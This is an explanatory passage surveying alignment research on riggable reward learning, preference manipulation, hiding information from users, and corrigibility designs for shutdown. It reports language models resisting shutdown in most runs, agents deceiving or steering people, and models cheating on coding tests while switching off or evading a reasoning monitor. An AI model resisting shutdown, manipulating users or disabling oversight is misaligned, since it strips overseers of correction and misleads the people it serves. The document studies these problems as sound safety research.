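Rigging can make an agent score worse under every goal it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother costs 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. Yet asking the father scores higher under both the banker reward function (10 against 9) and the doctor reward function (1 against 0). Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, while any riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

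They also trained agents in a small grid where each step reduced the reward by 0.1 and the mother's answer counted as correct. When she was certain to say "banker", the agent walked over to ask her before collecting the money, and the extra steps lowered its score from 9.9 to 9.5. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", it avoided them. Without an answer, it scored itself by the average of the two reward functions, so it collected the money and recorded a score of 4.9, although the doctor's reward function would have given it −0.1. An agent that avoids asking is harder to notice than one that asks leading questions, because there is no question to object to.

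### Why an ideal Bayesian learner gains nothing

The robot with the desk goes wrong because it treats "tidy" as settling the matter however it asked. A Bayesian learner treats the answer as evidence about a goal the person already had. Suppose half of all people want the desk tidied, and everyone answers the neutral question accurately. The leading question gets "tidy" from everyone who wants that and from 80 per cent of those who don't, which makes 90 per cent overall. After hearing "tidy", the learner's belief that the person wants a tidy desk is

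0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56.

After "leave it", the belief is 0. The average over the two answers is 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.5, exactly where it started. The same holds for any question:

average of P(θ | answer) over the possible answers = P(θ).

A question can make the learner more certain, but the learner can't expect it to move the belief in a chosen direction.

The leading question is also less useful. Suppose tidying is worth 10 to people who want it, leaving the desk alone is worth 4 to people who want that, and the wrong choice is worth 0. The neutral question then yields 7 on average. With the leading question, the learner tidies for everyone who says "tidy", which is right for 50 per cent of people and wrong for 40 per cent. It correctly leaves the desk alone for the other 10 per cent, so the average is 5 + 0.4 = 5.4. The Bayesian learner therefore asks the neutral question. The first robot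 would have produced the same 5.4 for its users but calculated its own reward as 9.4.

This result depends on several assumptions. The person's goal has to exist before the question, and the question must not change it. The learner has to score the outcome by that goal, not by whichever goal it ends up believing the person has. It also has to use the same probabilities to predict an answer and to interpret it. A robot that has learned by trial and error that a leading question gets "tidy" 90 per cent of the time, but still takes every "tidy" at face value, again gains only 2.4. If the robot wrongly believes that both questions are neutral, it has no reason to prefer the leading one, but it will misread the answer if it does ask that question.

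To discount a steered answer correctly, a system needs to know how far it steered the person. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, measured how people's beliefs shifted in 1,035 conversations with language models about everyday advice. The best models' predictions of these shifts correlated only moderately with the real ones (r of about 0.3 to 0.5), and some models consistently overestimated or underestimated them. Detecting manipulative tactics didn't help much, because their presence did not correlate with the size of the shift. The study concerns beliefs, not preferences, but it suggests that current models would be bad at discounting their own influence.

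### When a stable average is not enough

A Bayesian learner with a fixed true goal satisfies the uninfluenceable condition. If designers require only that the agent's actions leave the average learned reward function unchanged, the agent can still manipulate the result. In a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which colour the agent plays, and the agent normally gets a reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards but not the colours, so that it gets a reward if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

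In a milder version on the grid, each parent was equally likely to give either answer, and the agent asked the father, who was closer. It expected 5.2 points but earned 2.45 by the mother's standard, because she would have disagreed with his answer half the time.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a fix that works for any learning process. An agent told to maximize the reward function that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write that function itself. If its goal is instead the reward function that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing one, because what it writes is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there. In the grid, an agent whose goal was set by what the mother would say went straight for the money when it already knew her answer, and earned 5.0 when it had to ask.

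The repair requires the designers to specify in advance which hypothetical answer counts, and to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. It is also hard to combine with correcting a system as it runs. Armstrong and colleagues write that if people can modify the learning process at that stage, it will "almost certainly be riggable". If a person watches a robot work and corrects it when it does something unexpected, the robot can influence the corrections by changing its behaviour.

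### Preferences that really change

Discounting an answer that the system steered doesn't help if the person comes to mean it. Suppose a robot earns 4 points a week for leaving a person's desk alone, as the person prefers. It drops hints until they sincerely prefer the desk tidy, and from then on it earns 10 points a week for tidying. Even if the hints annoy the person enough to lose the robot 30 points, the extra 6 points a week make up the loss in five weeks. A Bayesian learner could track the person's preferences perfectly throughout and still have this incentive, because its estimates stay correct when it changes the preferences themselves.

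*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such cases by letting θ, the person's reward function, change over time and in response to the system's actions. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. Bob objects at first, so the first exposure scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores +100. If each exposure is scored by Bob's preferences at that moment, three exposures total +100, and exposing him is the best policy over any period of three steps or more.

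They prove a general version for cases where a person's preferences can change once and irreversibly. A system that plans far enough ahead and scores each moment by the preferences held at that moment will bring the change about if the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it. Making the system plan only one step ahead removes some of these incentives but not all. A short-sighted recommender chooses clickbait because it gets an immediate click, while one that plans further ahead would account for the user's later disillusionment.

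Scoring everything by the person's original preferences would make the goal uninfluenceable, since the system can no longer alter what those preferences were. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will work to keep him one. It can even push people away from the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though this scores −10 per step by his new preferences.

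Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences count:

| Objective | Preferences that score each action | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in old views, or makes Derek miserable |
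| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Can't help people improve on that course, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that moment, with any influence on them forbidden | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that moment, planning one step ahead | Rewards clickbait |
| Privileged reward | A set that the designers judge correct | Someone has to make that judgement |
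| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Recommender systems that maximize clicks come closest to real-time reward. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, since people rate an answer after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which allows a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. It permits influence that all versions welcome, but the two versions of Bob disagree about the conspiracy theories, so the system does not influence him.

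The examples are tiny and assume that the system knows exactly how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because no objective works well even with full knowledge. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe an example retold as welcome influence. A formula for the scores therefore can't always distinguish education from manipulation, and the designers have to decide which changes of mind count as legitimate.

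### Hiding information from the person

A system can also affect a correction by changing what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines assistants that share the human's goal when the assistant and the human each see only part of the world. An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same reward but given the human more information.

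If the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, the two can always do as well as possible without such actions. In one example, the assistant installs software on a machine with logging switched off, and the installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterwards earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed, so a person who can't tell whether it worked does best to skip the experiment and get 0. If the assistant switches logging on, the person can see whether the installation failed, runs the experiment only after a success, and earns 0.5 on average, so the assistant does best to reveal its failures.

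Private information can reverse this, as it can in the off-switch game. Suppose a person lists the available versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the rest of the system. If it can't send a message, its best action is to hide the versions that won't, so that the person picks one that works. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant has no need to hide anything if it can tell the person everything it knows. They also prove that interference is never strictly necessary when judged by the assistant's whole policy. Someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one.

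A second motive for misleading the user is to learn what they want. For example, a user might be choosing between two computers that both rely on ordinary processors, while the assistant needs to know whether they would prefer one built around graphics chips. If the assistant makes one of the two look like a graphics machine, the user's choice reveals their preference. This deception is unnecessary if the user and the assistant can communicate freely.

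The third motive comes from human error. A person has to choose between two command options. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values, while a summary shows only which option is better, so a reader of the summary expects that option to be worth 4. Under the usual model of people as roughly sensible, with β = 1, a reader of the summary earns about 3.93 on average, compared with about 3.86 for a reader of the manual. The manual reader makes more mistakes when the difference is only 1, and these lose more value than the reader gains by choosing slightly better when the difference is 7.

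Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products in which the assistant and the human each knew different things about the products. When the assistant had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average reward. The best number to hide rose as the assistant knew more, although hiding too many wasted what the human knew. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which meant making the choice itself.

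All these assistants have the right goal. But a user who sees a shortened list can't tell whether the assistant removed useless options or inconvenient ones, and if the assistant's compatibility check is faulty, the user can't see the error to correct it. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they hide something and let users override it. They also cite experiments from 2024 in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues reduced deception in small language models by training them against a monitor that had access to their whole record of actions instead of only the outcome.

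### Neutral questions that reduce correction

When a robot can't tell why someone pushed it, or an agent can't tell why someone shortened an email, the obvious safeguard is to ask, but even a fair question may make later corrections less likely. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, each with two options and the drawbacks of both. Everyone received one sound answer and two that broke a stated requirement.

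People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the assistant's answers, asked for fewer changes, and accepted more answers as they were, including faulty ones. They were more likely to miss a fault in a part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, the assistant might ask whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, follow their choice, and still miss the one-week deadline for installation.

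The questions came with answers tailored to the replies, so the study can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer. The researchers had also prepared the assistant's questions and answers in advance, so it wasn't trying to steer anyone. But a system trained to minimize corrections could learn to ask questions for this effect, whether or not the replies improved its work.

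## Goals designed to accept updates through designated channels

An agent with a fixed goal has the same reason to resist a new goal as it has to avoid its off switch. A robot whose goal is clean floors expects fewer of them if its owners switch it to washing windows, even if it knows they meant it to wash windows all along. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the name "corrigible" to agents that tolerate or assist correction despite this incentive.

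Philosophers disagree about how much the incentive matters. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, including respecting what people want, and that staying switched on can serve one of these goals without serving them all taken together. The evidence from language models is also mixed. In an experiment that Thorstad reviews, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining either how or why to comply.

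Unclear instructions therefore probably caused much of the resistance. But clearer instructions help only if a system follows them, and several researchers have tried to design goals that give it no reason to resist.

### Making an agent indifferent to its off switch

Soares and colleagues studied an agent with a shutdown button. The agent scores points for doing its task if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does. The reward for shutting down is hard to choose.

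Suppose the task is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button half the time. For a cost of 1, the agent can distract them, which lowers the chance of a press to 10 per cent, or alarm them, which raises it to 90 per cent. The agent's average score then depends on the shutdown reward (these numbers are invented):

| Shutdown reward | Does neither | Distracts the programmers | Alarms the programmers |
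|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for shutdown is too low, the agent prevents the button press, and if it is too high, the agent provokes one. Only a reward close to the value of the task leaves the agent with no reason to do either. But that value changes as the agent works. An agent that started out indifferent would resist shutdown if the task went better than expected, because finishing it would then be worth more than the reward.

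Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, which Carey later tried as a repair for the faulty machine. It adjusts the reward continually. If the button is pressed, the agent receives its shutdown score plus a correction:

correction = expected task score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does.

Both outcomes then have the same expected value, and each action is worth what it would achieve if nobody pressed the button. In the example, each manipulation is worth 9 and doing neither is worth 10.

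Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three requirements for a switch between two goals. The agent should not want to prevent the switch's use, should not want to cause it, and should want to keep the switch working. Soares and colleagues found that their version fails the last requirement completely. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and the effort of adding a command that halts the machines when someone presses the button would lower its score by 0.01. The agent won't add the command, even if the shutdown score includes a penalty of 1,000 for machines that keep running, because the correction offsets the whole penalty and leaving the command out still scores 0.01 higher.

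In the other failure, the agent behaves as though pressing the shutdown button after bad news prevented the bad news. For example, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected task score given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after a bad outcome, so that people would press the button.

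Soares and colleagues also rejected penalizing an agent for deception, manipulation and blocking the button, because an agent that still gains by keeping its goal would search for a method that isn't penalized. They ended the paper without a solution.

### A refusal the agent has no reason to use

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, which first appeared in October 2025 and was revised in August 2026, counterintuitively begins by giving the agent the power to refuse any update that arrives through a designated channel. In *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a blog post about the same method, the "Shutdown" button becomes a "Please Shut Down" button.

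The method then builds a new goal out of the old one:

1. For each possible action, the agent predicts how well the original goal would turn out in the long run if it took that action and refused all updates.
2. This prediction becomes the action's score, even if the agent accepts updates.
3. A small bonus goes to any action that the agent combines with accepting updates.
4. The agent maximizes only the present score, which it receives after choosing an action but before carrying it out.

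In symbols, if Q(a, refuse) is the prediction for action a, then

score(a, refuse) = Q(a, refuse) and score(a, accept) = Q(a, refuse) + δ,

where δ is the bonus.

In Hudson's running example, an agent has to reach a target by crossing a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables the requests, but pressing it takes a detour. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 and the detour 8 if the agent refuses shutdown, the bonus is 1, and the tile triggers a request nine times out of ten.

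| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 1 | 11 |
| Detour to block requests, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Detour to block requests, accept shutdown | 8 | 9 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If the designers only forbade refusal, it would have to choose between 1 and 8 points, so it would take the detour. Under the transformed goal, the detour loses 2 points and brings no benefit, since the scores are already calculated as if any shutdown request would fail. The bonus then makes accepting shutdown better than refusing.

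The agent earns the bonus for being willing to accept a shutdown request, whether or not one arrives. If it earned the bonus only by shutting down, it would have a reason to step back onto the tile until a request came.

The agent also has to ignore future scores. If it added them up, it would lose all the scores it expected to earn later if it were replaced, so it would again have a reason to protect itself. Its behaviour still takes the long run into account, because each present score already contains a prediction about it. Since the agent receives the score before it acts, it can't raise the score by tampering with the scoring afterwards.

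The same agent would not build the arm that presses the button after tails. Its predictions assume that it refuses the shutdown, so the coin still lands tails half the time and the agent still gets nothing when it does. The average stays at 5, minus whatever the agent gives up to build the arm. For the same reason, the agent gains nothing by trying to influence the requests people send through the channel.

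### What the theorem covers

Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if a guarantee that it would survive designated updates never changes which actions are best. An agent with such a goal never chooses an action in order to prevent one of these updates. Hudson's main theorem is that the transformation turns any "basic" goal into a corrigible one. A basic goal attaches no value to which goal the agent has, so keeping floors clean qualifies, unlike "always remain a robot that wants clean floors".

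The theorem also shows that, until the first designated update signal arrives, the agent can achieve as much of the original goal as an agent that pursues it directly. This part assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has, apart from some chance that an update doesn't happen. The assumption fails if people treat the agent differently because of its goal, though Hudson expects that they would cooperate more readily with a corrigible agent. Hudson also proves that the agent will let people interrupt an action partway through and that, when the original goal is sure to survive updates, no other corrigible goal serves it better.

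These results describe the best actions for an agent that already has the transformed goal, but they don't show that training will produce such an agent. An agent has to refuse some updates during training to learn what happens after a refusal, although Hudson conjectures that the refusal rate could fall towards zero. A reader of the blog post objected that learning these predictions would take many steps with the uncorrected goal, which seems feasible only in a simulation. Hudson replied that starting from a pretrained model would shorten the process, and that training outside a simulation is difficult for any method of this kind.

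Giving the agent the ability to refuse shutdown also makes a training failure more dangerous. An agent that learned the original goal would take the direct route and refuse shutdown, for 10 points. The designers need good evidence that the agent learned the new goal before they rely on the "Please Shut Down" button.

### Gridworld tests

Hudson tested the transformation with small neural networks that moved around a grid. In one test, the agent had to cross two tiles, each with a 90 per cent chance of triggering a shutdown unless the agent had pressed a button to disable it. Only one tile was a designated channel. Hudson wanted the agent to leave that tile working, disable the other, and accept shutdown if it came.

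Across 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted the designated shutdown in 89 per cent of cases when both tiles started active and in 92 per cent when only the designated one did, about as often as the signal was sent. Agents trained in other ways accepted it less than 10 per cent of the time. Those that couldn't refuse learned to press the button that disabled the designated signal in 63 and 80 per cent of runs. When the designated signal was already off, agents with the transformed goal always reached the target.

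The other methods may look worse here than they would after longer training. One group of agents received 128 points for accepting shutdown and 32 for reaching the target, yet refused shutdown in at least three quarters of runs. An agent that had learned those rewards well would be unlikely to refuse so often. All the agents had started with practice runs in which they refused shutdown, and most of them apparently never unlearned this behavior.

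In the other test, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that collected only ripe fruit. Agents with the transformed goal accepted the update in 95 to 98 per cent of cases, while standard agents refused it in about 94 per cent. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid triggering them. They mostly left the supervised fruit alone, picking fewer than one piece on average, while standard agents picked about eight.

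A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful. When fruit was scarce, acceptance fell to 74 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the transformed goal.

### Language models that cheat in the open

The last experiment used prompts instead of training. Three language models received 64 coding tasks each, with tests that no honest solution could pass. The prompt told them to cheat, but warned that another language model would monitor their reasoning and that their code wouldn't run if the monitor detected the plan. In one version, the models could switch the monitoring off. In another, they had the same option, but their stated goal was to act as though they would switch it off, without doing so.

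| Average over three models | Told to pass without being caught | Given the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Switched off the monitoring | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models went on cheating but almost entirely stopped interfering with the oversight. The transformation should have this effect because it scores actions by the original goal, so if that goal rewards cheating, the new one does too until someone changes it. A corrigible agent can behave as badly as any other, but people can see what it is doing and stop it. Here, the monitor recognized nearly every case of cheating, including those a model had tried to hide.

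The drop to 1.0 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. The transformed goal included an explicit instruction not to switch off the monitoring, so the test partly measured whether the models follow instructions. Hudson did not test the ordinary goal with only that instruction added, which would have shown whether the rest of the wording mattered. The models also varied a great deal under the ordinary goal. GLM-5-Turbo switched off the monitoring every time, while GPT-OSS-120B, which often refused the task, switched it off in only 32.8 per cent of cases. Hudson expects the transformation to work more robustly if developers apply it during training, but does not test this on language models.

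### Corrections that can still fail

The transformed goal discourages blocking only if blocking takes some effort. If the button in the example were on the direct route, pressing it would score 11, the same as accepting shutdown, and the agent might do either. Hudson therefore recommends building the channel so that disrupting it always takes at least a little effort.

Blocking the shutdown signal can also be a side effect of the best action. Suppose a slightly shorter route, worth 10.5, would cut the cable that carries the signal. With the bonus it scores 11.5, so the agent takes it, though not in order to avoid shutdown. The same agent wouldn't spend 1 point on mending a broken cable, because that would lower its score from 11 to 10. Soares and colleagues wanted agents that repair safety measures, or at least report the damage. The blog post suggests a network of signals that includes a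 dead man's switch, which shuts the agent down if any channel stops working. The agent might still cut the cable, but it would accept the shutdown that followed.

Hudson extends the method to agents that build other agents. The agent can also refuse updates on behalf of anything it creates, and it loses more points for creating an agent that isn't corrigible than it could ever gain by doing so. This would deal with the machinery on the building site if the designers could list every action that creates such an agent. Hudson assumes they have the list and leaves the general definition open.

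Accepting an update also doesn't undo harm that has already happened. A corrigible robot that spills coffee on a laptop will let someone stop it, but the laptop may already be damaged. Hudson treats caution about irreversible actions as a separate problem.

The guarantee applies only to designated channels. In the gridworld, the agent was supposed to disable the other shutdown signal. Hudson has a good reason for this, since a stranger could easily sabotage an agent that gave way to every attempt to stop it. But the people in earlier sections often corrected a system by whatever means was nearest, such as grabbing the robot's arm or resizing a server in the web console. An agent built this way may resist them as firmly as it would resist a saboteur. The blog post acknowledges that the agent still has an incentive to resist people's use of undesignated channels, but suggests that it will have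 less reason to act on that incentive if it expects people to use the designated ones first. Designers could add more channels, such as a code phrase or a firm push on the arm, but each new channel could also be triggered by accident or used by an intruder.

Someone has to decide who may use each channel and for what. The transformed agent scores its actions as though it had refused the update, so its scores don't depend on whether the new goal is better or worse than the old one. Hudson warns that people could use this to switch an agent from a goal that benefits society to one that serves private interests, and mentions voluntary commitments, regulation and oversight bodies as possible protections. The intruder with the stolen console password would be at least as dangerous with access to such a channel.

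### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes obedience part of the goal instead. The agent receives five separate scores, listed here from the highest weight to the lowest:

- waiting for a person's permission before acting;
- leaving the off switch as likely to work as it was before;
- telling the truth;
- avoiding actions that close off future options;
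- doing the task.

The agent maximizes the weighted sum, and the weights have to be far enough apart that gains on the lower-weighted terms can't make up for a loss on the top one. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Waiting scores +1 and acting without permission scores −1, so at the top weight of 10, an agent that doesn't wait loses 20 points. Truthfulness can change the total by 12 points, caution by 5, and a task scored between −1 and +1 by 2. Together these come to 19 points, which isn't enough to make up for the 20 lost by acting without permission.

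Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game where each side sees only part of the situation, every optimal agent of this kind waits for permission, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and acts cautiously, and does the task as well as it can within those limits. This holds regardless of what each side knows or how often the human errs. In the original game, the machine waits because it can learn about the goal from the human's decision, but this machine is rewarded for waiting whatever the human decides.

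Since the agent waits even for people who make bad decisions, obedience alone doesn't ensure a good outcome. To show that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that the human stops the agent whenever stopping looks better given what they know, and that shutting down at the start does no harm on average. The first assumption is hard to meet for someone who has to approve every action an agent takes. The need for approval also illustrates Thorstad's broader complaint that technical solutions to the shutdown problem tend to make systems much less useful. Hudson's agent works without asking for approval and has to respond only when an update arrives.

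For tasks with many steps, Nayebi gives an upper limit on the chance that the agent ever acts without permission, lies or takes an irreversible step, even if it has learned its scores imperfectly and plans imperfectly. But the conditions are very restrictive. Let D be the smallest of the three safety margins that the theorem uses. The formulas for the margins force the weights to add up to more than 5D, while the theorem requires

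D > 2 × (sum of the weights) × γ / (1 − γ),

where γ is how much a reward at the next step counts compared with one now. (The sum counts the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible score.) Both can hold only if γ is below 1/11, so the theorem covers only agents that care very little about the next step and hardly at all about the one after it.

The limit also becomes looser with every round. Even at γ = 1/11, ten rounds multiply the combined error by about 2.6 billion, and a smaller γ multiplies it by more. Unless learning and planning are almost perfect, the limit is therefore too loose to be useful for tasks with many rounds. The one-round result supports the design much more strongly.

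Unlike Hudson's transformation, the design gives the agent a reason to protect the off switch. An agent with the weights above wouldn't cut the cable to gain half a point on its task. But the score for the switch penalizes any change in how likely the switch is to work, so the agent would lose as many points for repairing a broken switch as for breaking a working one.

Nayebi also considers agents that someone has tampered with. No program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these rules, because such a program could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. An inspector could feasibly check an agent over a limited number of steps but couldn't certify it permanently.

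In this game, the human can only allow an action or stop it. Someone who wants the robot to carry a cup lower can't say so through this channel. They can refuse the path it proposes and hope it suggests a lower one, or they can push the arm, which the game's rules don't cover.
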